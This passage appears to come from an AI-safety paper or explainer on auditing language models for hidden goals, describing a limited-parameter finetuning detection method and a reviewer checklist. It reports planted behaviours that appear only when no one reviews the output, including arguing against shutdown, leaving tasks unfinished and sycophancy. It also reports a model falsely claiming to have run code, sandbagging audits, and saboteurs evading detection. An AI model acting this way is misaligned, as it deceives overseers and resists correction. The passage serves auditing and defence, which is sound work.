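Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, came closer to ruling out rivals. Their method relies on the idea that a model with a hidden behaviour needs less training to show it openly. They collect examples of one candidate behaviour and train the model on them, but allow only a small, randomly chosen share of its trainable parameters to change. They then compute the ratio

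score after limited training / score after full training,

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A high ratio suggests that the model already had it.

Kane and colleagues planted a different behaviour in each of five copies of a small model, including sycophancy, leaving tasks unfinished and arguing against its own shutdown. Each copy showed its behaviour only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten standard attempts to expose the behaviours couldn't distinguish these copies from harmless ones. The researchers then trained every copy on every behaviour, changing 5% of the parameters. In four of the five copies, the planted behaviour emerged almost as strongly as after full training, while the other behaviours didn't.

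The exception was the copy that left tasks unfinished, which learned that behaviour as slowly as the other copies did. An auditor who ruled out every behaviour that a model learned slowly would have ruled out the correct one for this copy. The method can also fail if too many parameters change, because every model then learns the behaviour, or if too few change, because no model does.

The method also worked on behaviours nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had found that the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A large prompt search had found no cases of the model lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters changing, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

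Choosing among five candidates takes only 2.3 bits, far fewer than the 50 needed to choose among 2^50. If every candidate needed its own examples and training run, we could eliminate only one at a time. But the examples may not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. In another experiment, Kane and colleagues used examples that were only related to it, and the method still separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original. For a model sceptical of AI laws, they used examples of dismissing internal safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. One set of examples might therefore test a group of candidates, although nobody has shown how large such a group could be. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

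### What a reviewer should check

Suppose a developer claims to have ruled out every alternative to the intended goal. A reviewer could ask the following questions.

- **Who wrote the list, and when?** The developer should write it before seeing the results and explain why it is complete. If the intended goal had a prior of 0.5, a claim of 99% confidence requires all the unlisted goals that fit the results to have a combined prior of no more than about 0.005.
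- **What counts as one goal?** The developer should state which situations the count covers and whether the prompt and memory can change. Merging goals that behave alike in training could hide the difference that matters.
- **Which numbers rest on a proof, which on a measurement, and which on an assumption?** A proved limit on the number of networks doesn't justify a list of 2^50 goals. For that, the developer needs evidence that the model's goal is a pointer to a concept, such as an experiment that changes the supposed pointer and redirects the model's behaviour.
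- **Which result counts against each rival?** For every goal or family on the list, the developer should identify an observation that it predicted wrongly. The explanation should say what the model must have believed and been able to do. Mixtures of goals need their own tests.
- **Would the method have found the rival if it had been there?** The developer can plant similar goals in copies of the model and have auditors look for them. The trial should also include harmless copies, to measure false alarms. When Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included misleading but harmless models, auditors classified only two of five correctly even with their best methods.
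- **How rare could a failure be and still escape the tests?** The answer should be a number, such as one in 700 for 2,100 clean and independent transcripts. The reviewer should also ask for the individual results, since averages hid two of the three saboteurs from Anthropic's automated agent.
- **Could the model recognise the tests, or has it trained on them?** If so, passing may show only that it has learned how to behave in tests.
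- **How long does the conclusion last?** The developer should say what would trigger a new audit, including further training and access to a shared memory that other copies of the model can edit.
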